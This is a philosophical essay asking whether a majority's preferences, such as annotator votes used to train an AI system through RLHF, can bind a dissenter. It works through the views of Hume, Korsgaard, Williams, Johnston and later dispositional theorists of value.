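# Whether Aggregated Human Preferences Can Bind People Who Disagree

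## What it would mean for other people's preferences to bind someone

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into a single ranking, score or choice. Examples include elections, opinion surveys, the welfare functions economists use to compare policies, and the training of AI systems on human ratings. Social choice theory studies how best to combine the preferences. The subject here is what obligations the result can create for someone who never shared the winning preference, which is a question for moral and political philosophy.

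Suppose a developer shows a hundred people two answers that an AI assistant could give to a contested moral question, such as whether it is wrong to help a terminally ill person to die. Answer A gives a verdict, while answer B sets out both sides without giving one. Sixty people prefer A and forty prefer B, so the developer trains the system to give A. One of the forty later works for an advice service that requires its staff to use the system. Is she bound in any way by what the sixty preferred?

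A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether she states it, shows it in her choices or leaves others to infer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective and comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to somebody, so "sixty people prefer A" does not mean "A is better". They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, so the sixty may have thought both answers poor. Some of them may have agreed with the verdict while others just liked a short answer, and the count does not show which. Attitude is a wider term that covers any state of favouring or disfavouring something, including feelings and desires. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. The case uses majority rule, whereas a rule that kept the proportions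 would have given A a score of 0.6. A dissenter is a person to whom someone applies an aggregate standard and who does not share the preference that prevailed in it, whether or not she has protested.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one established way to make a language model's behaviour reflect people's ratings. A language model first learns to predict which words come next in a large body of text, and with only that training it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four further steps. Annotators, whom the developer pays or recruits to compare outputs, rank several possible answers. Where more than one annotator has ranked the same answers, the developer combines the rankings. The developer then uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, which can give any output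 a single score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that score highly, so the annotators' preferences also govern answers that none of them saw.

### Influence, restriction, permission, authority

The vote influences what the dissenter reads. If eleven of the sixty voters had chosen differently, the assistant would be giving her answer B. Months of reading verdicts may also shift her opinions. An experiment could establish these causal effects, but they don't settle whether she ought to go along with the vote, just as advertising can influence people without obliging them to buy anything.

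The vote may also restrict her. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) uses "coercion" broadly, to mean restricting other people's freedom to act as they desire. One example is a self-driving car that, without commanding anyone to slow down, will not go above a certain speed because of the norms its makers built in. If anyone is coercing the car's users, it is the people who chose the constraint, much as someone can coerce a partner by limiting what she can do with her bank account. Whether such a constraint is coercive depends on the alternatives. A user whose assistant refuses to buy meat, but who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, is no more coerced than a person whose local supermarket is vegan.

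That is why the dissenter in the case *has* to use the system. The restriction is still narrow, because she cannot get a two-sided answer from this assistant but can think and read what she likes. It becomes more serious if her job is to pass the assistant's answers on to callers. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion more narrowly, as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. On that definition, answer A does not coerce her, though an employer who threatens to dismiss her for refusing to use the system might. The wide sense is more useful here because it covers what she would complain about.

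Legitimacy, in the sense this subject needs, is the moral permissibility of holding and using power over people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) credits a view of this sort to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, while others, among them the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, hold that a legitimate authority also creates a duty to obey. The weaker sense is useful because power can be permissible without creating that duty. The philosopher William Edmundson holds that a state may be justified in issuing directives even if its citizens have not even a provisional duty to obey them. Similarly, the developer might be within its rights to sell an assistant that gives verdicts, and the advice service within its rights to buy it, without the dissenter having any reason to treat A as the right thing to tell a caller. She might still owe them some restraint, such as not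 sabotaging the system. Sociologists who follow Max Weber use "legitimacy" to mean people's *belief* that a power is rightful. A survey in which most users accept the assistant would establish legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it would not show that anyone may impose the assistant on those who do not accept it.

Authority is a stronger claim than any of these. Normative authority is the standing of a person, procedure or standard to give others reasons to comply even when they disagree with the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes this from an expert's standing. A doctor's diagnosis gives people a reason to believe something, whereas a government with authority that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to follow it. The claim comes in different strengths. Flanigan's *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* (2019) first asks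 whether people have any reason to obey, and then whether those reasons amount to an obligation. Raz defends a demanding version, in which an authoritative directive excludes and replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on, so that she does not weigh it against them.

Steingrüber and Baum think that authority is usually irrelevant to AI, since the question arises only where a system issues commands or makes claims on people. Answer A is a few lines of text, so it is unclear what the dissenter would be complying with. The vote could give her a reason to believe the verdict, to repeat it to a caller, or merely to tolerate it as the assistant's output. These require very different arguments, so a defender of the vote should say which they mean.

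The defender should also say who has the reason. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over developers. On his view, a representative group of annotators might act as a "mini-legislature" whose judgements give the company reasons to train its model accordingly, provided the company consents, which he thinks is probably necessary. Even if he is right and the company must train the system to give A, it would take a further argument to show that the dissenter is also bound, because the company cannot consent for her.

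### "Because I told you to"

A reason to do something is normally one of its merits, such as the health benefits of exercise. Authority gives reasons of another kind, which philosophers call content-independent. These are reasons to do something because of who or what requires it, whatever the merits of the act. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, gives the example of a parent who tells a child to go to bed and, when the child asks why, replies, "Because I told you to", without mentioning the benefits of sleep. If the parent says "Eat your peas" instead, the child has a reason of the same weight to obey. If a stranger tells the child to go to bed, the child has no such reason. The content of the order determines which act the child has a reason to do, but the source determines whether there is a reason and how much it weighs.

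Both substitutions can be applied to the vote. Suppose that sixty people had preferred B. Anyone who thinks the vote has authority must accept that this result would have had the same claim on the people who wanted a verdict. Defenders who object that B would have been the wrong answer are relying on the merits of A rather than on the vote. Suppose instead that the result stays the same, but the sixty voters are the developer's own employees, or residents of a country where the dissenter has never lived. If their preferences would have less of a claim on her, the defender has to identify the fact about the original hundred that explains the difference.

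Authority still has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority gives the example of a manager whose instructions override an employee's view of the most efficient way to work, but perhaps not the objection that a task is dangerous or immoral. Adams likewise argues that authority can be content-independent even if egregiously unjust laws bind nobody. A defender of the vote can therefore rule out some results, as long as A is not the only one left.

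The comparison with the parent is weak in one respect, because the parent meant to give an order, while sixty people who picked the answer they liked better told nobody to do anything. They may not even have known that their choice would govern what others read. Coyne replies that authority in his sense does not need commands. He does think the wording of the task matters, because "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for a report, while a question about whether the system should be able to produce an output calls for something closer to a ruling.

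### Evidence, standard or decision

If the vote gives the dissenter a reason, the kind of reason depends on the role the defender assigns to the vote. A vote can be evidence of what is good, the standard that makes things good, or a decision that settles a dispute. Coyne distinguishes the questions developers ask annotators in much the same way.

Other people's preferences might bind someone as evidence. Whether an assistant has given the correct dose of a medicine does not depend on what anyone prefers, but annotators who know about medicine can help to find out. Treating the moral question this way makes the sixty witnesses, whose reliability has to be defended. Their reliability depends on whether they knew anything about the subject, whether they judged separately or followed one another, and whether there is a truth for them to be reliable about. The dissenter can reply with evidence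 of her own, and if hers is better, she no longer has a reason to defer to the vote, since its accuracy was the only reason to do so.

Offensiveness works differently, because whether a word from a popular song is offensive in some community depends on what its members take offence at. Their attitudes are the standard, and an outsider who insists that the word is inoffensive there is wrong about a social fact. To use the vote this way on the moral question, a defender must show that moral goodness also depends on a group's attitudes, and that this group's attitudes settle it for the dissenter too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) objects that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. The defender has to answer that, on moral goodness, there is nothing for the group as a whole to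 be mistaken about. Also, if the attitudes of a whole society are the standard, the hundred voters are only a sample of it, and a 60 to 40 split in a random sample of that size is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with anything from an even split to a 70 to 30 split in the society.

If the vote is treated as a decision, Coyne writes, annotators can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Someone defending the result then has to justify the procedure, by explaining why these people voted, why a bare majority was enough, and why there had to be a single answer, but does not have to show that A is better than B. Coyne notes that majority rule has a stronger claim on the losers when there are many votes on many issues, because they have other chances to win. The dissenter had only one vote on one question. It is also doubtful that her case, unlike a speed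 limit, required a single answer, since an assistant could give A to some users and B to others.

Coyne would not use annotators as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Contested moral questions seem to fit that description, but disagreement does not show that there is no standard. Many people who argue about assisted dying think the question has a right answer. Coyne himself favours giving annotators authority over whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election, though he grants that there is a fact about who won.

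The hundred may instead have none of these roles. In what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers and try to judge as the designers would, and the designers overrule them when they get it wrong. He cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on its language model InstructGPT, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. That may be a sensible way to run a training project, but it gives the developer no basis for telling the dissenter that the public has decided.

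A vote can be both evidence and a decision. Coyne borrows the political philosopher David Estlund's comparison with a jury, whose verdict gives people reason to comply both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are drawn at random. Each reason needs its own support, but a defender can evade objections by switching between them. When the dissenter shows that the sixty knew little about the subject, the defender calls the result a democratic choice. When she then points out that nobody chose them to represent her, the defender argues that so many people are unlikely to be wrong.

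### Questions for judging such a claim

The questions below follow the order of the report. An unfavorable answer to one of them need not defeat the whole claim. For example, if attitudes cannot make anything good, the vote fails as a standard but might still bind people as a decision.

1. Does the claim concern influence, restriction, legitimacy or authority? If authority, who has the reason to comply, and what would complying involve?
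2. Can feelings and attitudes give anyone reasons, and can one person's attitudes give reasons to another?
3. Does what a group favours, or would favour with full information and careful reflection, define what is valuable for people who do not favour it?
4. Which preferences went into the count, and should all of them have done? Some of the sixty may have been voting on what *other* people ought to hear.
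5. What follows from the combined result, and would another reasonable aggregation rule have produced a different one?
6. If a reward model did the combining, what became of the forty?
7. Is the majority's preference evidence that the dissenter is wrong?
8. What grounds the result's authority over her: her consent, some service it does her, an equal say in making it, or a justification that she could accept?
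9. Do the people who rated the answers speak for anyone besides themselves?
10. What can the developer do for her if she still disagrees?

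## Whether feelings and attitudes have authority, and over whom

Suppose one of the sixty people who preferred answer A did so because he disapproves of evasion. He feels that setting out both sides for someone in distress, and then stopping, abandons that person. The dissenter doesn't feel this, and she thinks it is presumptuous for a company to sell verdicts on assisted dying. His disapproval seems to give him a reason to choose A. Whether sixty such attitudes can bind her depends partly on whether his can give her any reason at all.

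### Hume on sentiment

David Hume argues in *Of Virtue and Vice in general* (1740), part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that moral judgement rests on feeling. Moral opinions move people to act or stop them from acting, but reason only discovers truths. A truth alone moves nobody, though it may show a person where to find something she already wants, so moral opinions cannot come from reason alone. Hume also argues that an oak sapling that outgrows and destroys its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a son who murders his father. Nobody blames the sapling, so the son's guilt cannot consist in that relation. Hume answers the objection that the son chose to kill by saying that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation. He also denies that the guilt is any other fact about the deed. Someone who examines a wilful murder will find motives, passions and thoughts,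 but no vice until she looks into herself and finds a feeling of disapproval.

For Hume, a dislike is a moral sentiment only if it comes from considering a character in general, apart from our own interests. We may respect an enemy's good qualities even though they harm us. This condition would exclude some of the sixty, since a voter who chose A because it was quicker to read has a preference but not a moral sentiment. In his later essay "Of the Standard of Taste", Hume asks whose feelings should set the standard.

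Hume also complains that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then, without warning, start telling people what they ought to do. "Ought" expresses a new relation, so they should explain how it follows from statements that do not contain it. Anyone who argues from "sixty of the hundred preferred A" to "the dissenter ought to accept A" should therefore explain that step. The same applies to feelings. The voter's disapproval of B is a fact about him, and we need a further premise to conclude from it what anyone, including him, ought to do.

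### What explains a moral claim and what justifies it

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) distinguishes what justifies morality's claims on people from what explains why people accept them. She calls the demand for a justification "the normative question". One of her examples is Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion that politicians invented virtue to control people. This might reasonably explain how moral practices arose, but people who believed it would stop giving up what they most wanted for the sake of virtue. Similarly, a psychologist might explain all sixty votes by the voters' upbringing and the wording of the task, and the dissenter could accept that explanation and still ask why she should go along with them.

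Korsgaard finds four answers in modern moral philosophy, and they have different implications for a person who lacks the relevant attitude. Voluntarists, such as Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf, trace obligation to the command of someone with legitimate authority, so lacking the attitude does not excuse a person under that authority. Korsgaard compares this to a philosophy department that requires its students to take logic. She can give other students excellent reasons to study logic, but she can require only her own students to take the course, even if they think it pointless.

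It is hard to explain what entitles the legislator to command. Samuel Clarke, an early critic of Hobbes, asked why anyone has to keep the agreement that sets up a sovereign. If people already have a duty to keep agreements, some duties do not come from the sovereign. If the sovereign's authority is just the power to punish, a criminal who escapes punishment has done nothing wrong. Korsgaard sees the same problem in any attempt to derive authority from a natural force, including a psychological one. If obligations came from the strength of people's sympathy, a person without sympathy would have no obligations.

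Moral realists hold that moral claims bind people because they correctly describe facts about what people must do. On this view, a person who feels nothing about cruelty has missed a moral fact and still has the same duties as everyone else.

Korsgaard calls the third answer reflective endorsement and finds it in Hume and the twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams. On this view, moral feelings belong to human nature or to a way of life, and they have authority if people who reflect on them have reason to be glad of them. The hard case is Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks the rules of justice only when he can profit without damaging the system. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an argument that satisfies him. On Korsgaard's reading, Hume can still point out what the knave loses, because other people's disapproval damages a person's opinion of himself. Someone who lacks a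 moral feeling is, on this view, at most missing something that would be good for her to have.

A person may have the feeling and still find that it gives her no reason to act. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose client has left his money to medical research. After his death, she discovers a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could easily suppress it, but she would hate herself if she did. Having read Hume, she believes she disapproves of such acts only because they generally damage the system of justice, which this one would not. Her disapproval may be strong enough to stop her, but she would get rid of it if she could. The dissenter might be in a similar position if the sixty made her ashamed of preferring B without showing her anything wrong with it.

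Korsgaard defends the fourth answer, autonomy, which she develops from Kant. People can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. The desire becomes a reason only if they can endorse acting on it as a law for themselves, so obligation comes from each person's authority over herself. On this view, the voter's disapproval does not bind even the voter himself until he has endorsed it.

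Korsgaard thinks that people can obligate one another. She concedes that consistency alone does not show this, because a person who treats her own desires as reasons has to grant only that other people's desires are reasons *for them*. But she also argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. Someone who hears a friend call her name has a reason to stop, and if she walks on she will usually feel that she owes an excuse. An egoist can reply that this shows only how susceptible people are to pressure. Korsgaard then gives the example of a man tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop, so he has to grant that he is obliged to stop too.

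The "How would you like it?" argument gives authority to a victim's objection to his own treatment. The voter has no such objection, because the dissenter isn't doing anything to him. The dissenter could use the argument against the voter, because his preference is about what an assistant should tell people, including her.

### The argument that a feeling gives reasons only to its owner

Williams went further in his essay "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has. These include her loyalties, projects and habits of feeling. Sound deliberation can correct them, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol he mistakes for gin. Deliberation can also add new ones, for instance when a person vividly imagines what something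 would be like.

Williams discusses a contrary case from Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, as his ancestors did. Owen hates everything about military life and has no motivation that would lead him to join. Williams thinks the family are wrong if they mean Owen has this reason whatever his motivations are. He argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts on it, and that a consideration that could never move Owen, however well he deliberated, could not explain anything he did.

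Applied to the vote, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could lead her to be motivated to do it.
2. The voter's disapproval of evasion is one of his motivations, so it can give him a reason to choose A.
3. It is not one of the dissenter's motivations.
4. It can therefore give her a reason only through a motivation of her own, such as affection for him, loyalty to a promise or a wish to keep her job.
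5. She may have no motivation that would lead her to A by sound deliberation.
6. If so, his disapproval gives her no reason to accept A. If she does have such a motivation, her reason depends on that as well as on his feeling.

The conclusion still leaves her open to criticism. Williams allowed that other people can call a man who mistreats his wife selfish or brutal, but he denied that the man must have a reason to treat her better. Many philosophers think this is a good ground for rejecting step 1.

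### Feeling as a way of perceiving value

Step 2 is also open to doubt, because some motivations do not give even the person who has them a reason to act. In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) adapts an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which someone has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise but no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. The urge may be very effective in moving him to act, but it does not make sense of what he is doing, even to him. Johnston contrasts it with the revulsion that makes many experienced target-shooters wince and miss when they first try to shoot an animal, a feeling that does make sense of not wanting to shoot. He explains the difference by arguing that affect, his word for feelings of this kind, can be a refined form of perception that discloses value that is there anyway, and that its authority comes from what it discloses.

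If Johnston is right, the voter's feeling may concern the dissenter too. Johnston imagines a drinker who has pleasant hallucinations from hemlock tea when other people do not. The drinker should conclude that the tea is hallucinogenic *for him*, and it would be absurd to say that the others ought to be hallucinating. But a person who finds a scene beautiful when others are indifferent cannot just say that it is beautiful for him. He may decide that he was being sentimental, or that the others are blind to this kind of beauty. The voter could similarly claim that there is a coldness in answer B which the dissenter has not noticed. Williams could accept that the dissenter has a reason if she would come to feel that coldness by imagining the distressed person's situation. He and Johnston would disagree about whether she has a reason if no amount of imagining could make her feel it.

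Johnston's account gives little support to deciding by vote. If a feeling has authority because it reveals something, one perceptive voter could be right and the other ninety-nine wrong. Johnston also accepts that feelings can mislead, as when shame makes a person hear a slight where there was none. He thinks even an accurate feeling does not settle what someone should do overall, and has to be tested by experience. He allows that different animals may find different goods in the same surroundings, and that vultures may detect a good that people cannot. A dissenter might argue that people differ from one another in the same way, though Johnston does not say this.

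The argument is strongest for beauty, disgust and the other sensory values that Johnston mainly discusses. It shows that people who call a scene beautiful think they are saying more than that it pleases them. They could be wrong about that, and he expects some readers to call this a standoff. To break it, he argues that people who saw all value as a projection of their own feelings would be drawn away from other people and towards their own pleasant sensations. That might be a reason to hope that the projection view is false, but it is weak evidence against it.

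### Expressing an attitude without describing it

Hume writes that a person who calls an action vicious means only that his nature gives him a feeling of blame when he contemplates it. Taken literally, this rules out moral disagreement. If a voter says that B is wrong and a dissenter says that it is right, each is describing their own feelings, and both may be correct. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn avoid this by holding that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe them. The voter's disapproval then conflicts with the dissenter's approval.

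An expressivist need not say that B is wrong *because* the voter disapproves of it. In Blackburn's example, kicking a dog is wrong because of the pain to the dog, and a person who disapproves of dog-kicking will disapprove of it even in an imagined society where everyone approves. As Johnston describes the project, Blackburn starts from a psychology of attitudes and tries to justify talk of evaluative truth. The philosopher Peter Geach pressed a well-known objection to expressivism. People can say "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying, so expressivists have to explain what "wrong" means there.

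If expressivists can account for obligations that don't depend on anyone's feelings, a voter who favours A can coherently say that a dissenter ought to accept it whatever she feels. The dissenter can just as coherently say that she ought not to, and expressivism does not settle which of them is right. Nor does it support counting attitudes, although people sometimes infer from "moral judgements express attitudes" that we should find out which attitudes are most common. A survey could check moral judgements if they were *about* attitudes, but on Blackburn's view they are not. "Whatever most people favour is right" is therefore one more moral opinion, which the dissenter can reject.

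### Reasons without attitudes, and no reasons of this kind

Realists reject step 1 of the argument because they think people can have reasons that do not depend on their motivations. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He makes no factual mistake, and deliberating from these concerns may never lead him to avoid the agony. Step 1 then implies that he has no reason to avoid it, which is hard to believe.

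Korsgaard objects that realists offer only confidence. If someone has to face death rather than do wrong and asks whether she really must, she learns nothing from the answer "yes, it is true that you must". Korsgaard quotes Thomas Nagel, a realist about reasons, who remarked that finding one of his claims self-evident handicapped him in arguing for it. Realists can reply that a claim may be true even if they cannot convince a doubter. But realism is of limited use to a defender of the vote. If reasons do not depend on the dissenter's attitudes, they need not depend on the voters' attitudes either. The dissenter may well have a reason to accept A, but the defender would have to find it in the merits of A, and the vote would be at most evidence of those merits.

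J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that people who make moral judgements claim an authority independent of anyone's desires, but he denied that anything has such authority. In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, he argued that an objectively good end would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone acquainted with it would pursue it. It would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and people would need a special faculty to detect it. Mackie concluded that ordinary moral judgements are false, a position known as error theory. As Korsgaard says, he did not prove that objectively good ends could not exist.

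If Mackie is right, the voter is mistaken when he says that the dissenter morally ought to accept A, and so is the dissenter when she says that it is wrong to impose A on her. Both could still have reasons that depend on what they want, and Mackie thought people have good reasons of that sort to maintain a morality. People who want an assistant they can all live with might have a reason to accept the vote, but the dissenter would have such a reason only if she shared that aim or had another that the vote served.

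### What sixty attitudes add to one

Even if one voter's attitude gives the dissenter no reason, it does not follow that sixty voters' attitudes give none. Six people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, because each exerts some force and the forces add up. Attitudes also add up as forces, since the disapproval of sixty people is harder to bear than one person's and more likely to change what a company sells. But the case of the lawyer with the inconvenient will shows that a feeling can be powerful without being a reason, and making it more powerful does not make it a reason.

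The count is also just another fact about what people favour, so Hume's demand for an explanation applies to it as well. A defender's argument would have to look something like this:

1. Sixty of these hundred people prefer A.
2. If most members of a group of this kind prefer something, a person who does not prefer it has a reason to accept it.
3. So the dissenter has a reason to accept A.

The argument depends on the second premise, which a defender can support in several ways. One is that frustrating people's preferences is bad for them, so everyone has some reason to satisfy those preferences. On this view, even one person's preference has some weight, and the weight grows as more people share it. But the forty have preferences of the same kind, and the reason applies more directly to the developer, who decides what to supply, than to a dissenter who only reads it. A defender could instead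 treat the vote as evidence that A is better, as the standard that makes A better, or as a decision whose procedure creates an obligation.

A second vote on whether majorities bind everyone would not show that the first vote binds a dissenter. If eighty of the hundred voted yes, she could ask why that result binds her, and a third vote would raise the same question. Clarke similarly objected to Hobbes that an agreement cannot be what gives people a duty to keep agreements.

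At this step, we can ask the defender what makes this attitude a reason for someone who does not have it, beyond the fact that some people do.

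## Whether a group's shared or idealised attitudes define what is valuable for everyone

A defender of the vote could reply that value is whatever some group favours. If so, a dissenter who denies that A is better has got a fact wrong, like the outsider who thinks an offensive word is inoffensive. The dissenter could still ask Korsgaard's normative question, but the defender would have explained how other people's attitudes can make her judgement false.

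The hundred voters are unlikely to be the right group, since some of them may just have liked the shorter answer. Philosophers who hold this kind of view therefore specify whose attitudes count and under what conditions. Most appeal to idealised preferences, which are those people would have under improved conditions such as full information and careful reflection.

### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, starts from the view that every feeling is right because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On that view, a thousand people can feel differently about a poem without anyone being mistaken. Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in objects, but he points out that nobody consistently treats every feeling as right. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume explains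 that certain qualities naturally please or displease human beings, and that a defect in the person can block the effect, as a fever spoils the palate.

A true judge has few such defects. She has delicacy, which is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture, and she has practised judging works of the relevant kind and compared many of them. She is free from prejudice, so she ignores any friendship or quarrel with the author and judges the work from the point of view of its intended audience. She also has the good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume calls the joint verdict of such judges "the true standard of taste and beauty". He thinks very few people qualify. If three of the hundred voters did, their agreement would count for more than the preferences of the other ninety-seven.

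Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that the men had perceived something real, but not that leather spoils wine, which depends on how people respond to the taste of leather. So Hume's judges notice qualities that others miss, and they also set the standard, because their feelings about those qualities settle whether they are merits or faults.

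He also explains how someone who disagrees with the judges could come to accept their verdict. They show her a principle that her own taste confirms in clear cases, and then show that the same quality is present to a smaller degree in the case where she felt nothing. She has to conclude that the fault is hers. A count of votes would not give her such an argument. But the method depends on responses she already has, so it fails with a person who feels nothing even in the clear cases.

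Hume admits that the question of how to find these judges is embarrassing. He answers that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. He adds that the best works, such as Homer's, can be identified by the lasting admiration they receive across ages and countries. But he makes freedom from prejudice a condition of good judgement while calling the Qur'an a "wild and absurd performance" and using "a peasant or Indian" as his example of someone who would admire the coarsest painting, which suggests that good judges are harder to find than he thought.

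Hume thinks even true judges will differ because of their temperaments and the customs of their age and country. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one reader may love conciseness while another loves ornament. When neither side is to blame for such a difference, no standard can settle it. A voter who chose an answer because it was concise has a preference of this kind, and he has no ground for imposing it on a dissenter who likes a fuller one.

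Hume is less tolerant about morals. He counts it as a flaw in an ancient poem if the poet describes vicious behaviour without condemning it, and he thinks a man who is confident of his moral standard is right not to adjust his feelings to suit a writer. That does not settle a dispute in which both sides are confident. He also warns that moral agreement is partly verbal, because words such as "prudence" already imply praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise virtue, but Homer's Ulysses lies constantly and Fénelon's hero would rather risk his life than lie. Similarly, all hundred voters might want a compassionate answer but disagree about which of A and B is compassionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* cautions that people who read only this 1757 essay tend to miss how closely Hume's views on taste fit the rest of his philosophy.

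### Four ways to fill in the schema

Later philosophers have offered definitions with this general form:

*x is valuable if and only if group G would favour x in conditions C.*

These dispositional theories define value by how people are disposed to respond, even if they never get the chance. Roderick Firth proposed one in a 1952 article on the "ideal observer". Smith, Lewis and Johnston proposed three more in a 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*. They discussed their papers at length with one another and still disagreed.

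| Account | Group G | Favouring | Conditions C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any possible ideal observer | Moral approval | Knows and vividly imagines all the non-moral facts; impartial, dispassionate and consistent; otherwise a normal human being |
| Lewis | "We" | Desiring to desire x | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with x |
| Smith | All rational creatures | Desiring to do x | Reasoning in accordance with valid principles of practical reason |
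| Johnston | People considering whether to value x | Valuing x | Substantive reasonableness, meaning good sense about what to care about as well as how to get it |

On Firth's account, a dissenter who disapproves of something every ideal observer would approve of is mistaken, probably through ignorance, partiality or a failure of imagination. The sixty could also be mistaken in these ways, since none of them is an ideal observer either. If two ideal observers could react to A in different ways, A would be neither right nor wrong.

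Lewis states his definition as a schema and then asks who "we" are. A dissenter who has never imagined what it is like to be in distress and receive answer B may be mistaken about what she is disposed to value. But suppose she has imagined it as fully as anyone can and still does not value A. Then A is not a value if "we" includes her and the definition requires all of us to agree. If "we" excludes her, A may be a value for the others, but she hasn't made a mistake about it. Lewis did not think she must be irrational. He remarks, in a passage that Smith quotes to reject it, that it doesn't help to "juggle terms" by making the disposition to value genuine values a part of rationality.

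Smith thinks moral disapproval would make no sense without that connection. Philippa Foot had compared morally motivated people to the citizens of Leningrad defending their city in the siege, and thought that love of justice, like love of Leningrad, needs no backing from reason. Smith replies that a citizen of Leningrad cannot sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, because each loves the place where she grew up and neither has made a mistake. If caring about justice were like that, we could only dislike people who don't, as Smith dislikes people who constantly grin. Since we do disapprove of people who don't care about justice, we must think they are missing reasons that would move any rational creature. One such reason might come from what he calls the principle of limited altruism, that relieving someone's pain when you can is to that extent desirable. A dissenter who rejected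 a valid principle of this kind would be insensitive to the available reasons.

Simon Blackburn called the hope of proving nasty people unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy". Smith answers that malice may be one way of being insensitive to good reasons, and that our confidence in arithmetic also ultimately rests on dispositions we take for granted. He claims only that we *conceive* of morality as something reason requires, which leaves open whether any principle like limited altruism is valid. Even that principle would not settle a dispute between A and B, since the voter and the dissenter may both want to relieve the distressed person's pain but disagree about which answer does so.

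In Johnston's version, a dissenter who rejects a genuine value is also insensitive to reasons, even if she is consistent and pursues her own ends well. But deciding what is substantively reasonable to care about requires a value judgement, so even a survey of very well-informed people could not settle the question until someone had judged which of them were being reasonable.

### When idealised people still disagree

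All these accounts face a problem if people would still disagree in the ideal conditions. A theory that requires everyone's agreement then implies that nothing is valuable. A theory that gives each person or group its own values avoids that result but, like the literal reading of Hume, implies that the voter and the dissenter do not really disagree. Smith accepts that, if no suitable principles are valid, all judgements that something is right are strictly false. He adds that we might then prefer to change our concept of rightness, perhaps to a relativist one.

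Andy Egan has proposed a relativist theory that tries to preserve the disagreement between the voter and the dissenter. Roughly, when the voter says that A is valuable, he puts forward something that each listener can accept only by taking *herself* to be disposed to value A. A dissenter who refuses is therefore rejecting what the voter accepts. This explains why people argue about value. They hope, often correctly, that they are alike enough to agree eventually. But if the dissenter has no such disposition, what the voter said is false relative to her, and Egan's theory gives him no further grounds for criticising her.

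Sharon Street uses characters she calls ideally coherent eccentrics to examine how different two people could be without either making a mistake. One is a perfectly informed and consistent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He poses the same problem as Parfit's man who does not mind agony on future Tuesdays. Street accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people, and argues that this is easier to believe once we picture how unlike any real human being he would have to be. Other people would have every reason to stop him, though they could not say he was overlooking a reason of his own. The dispute about assisted dying is harder to dismiss as exotic, because the people on each side are ordinary human beings and many of them have thought about it carefully.

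Richard Holton gives the example of people who reject the ideal conditions themselves. The Muggletonians, a seventeenth-century English sect, believed that reason was the path of the Devil. They expected that if they became fully rational, they would want to blaspheme and would want their actual selves to blaspheme too. Yet they did not value blasphemy. Holton used them against Smith's claim that to value an act is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational. Even if the Muggletonians had a false idea of what reason is, telling one of them what his rational self would want would give him no reason he could recognise. A modern dissenter who thinks that detached reflection dulls people's moral sense is in much the same position.

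Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, challenges philosophers who define reasons by people's responses under certain conditions to avoid believing in reasons that exist independently of anyone's responses. He asks what makes any conditions, such as full information, the right ones.

1. She might say that informed people tend to favour ends that are worth pursuing anyway. Then those ends do not get their value from the responses.
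2. She might say that full information has authority in itself. That is also a fact about reasons which does not depend on anyone's response to it.
3. She might say that people would endorse full information in some further condition. Then she has to explain the authority of the further condition, and so on without end.
4. If the further condition is full information again, she has argued in a circle. A person who doubts whether informed responses have special authority will not be reassured that informed people approve of them.

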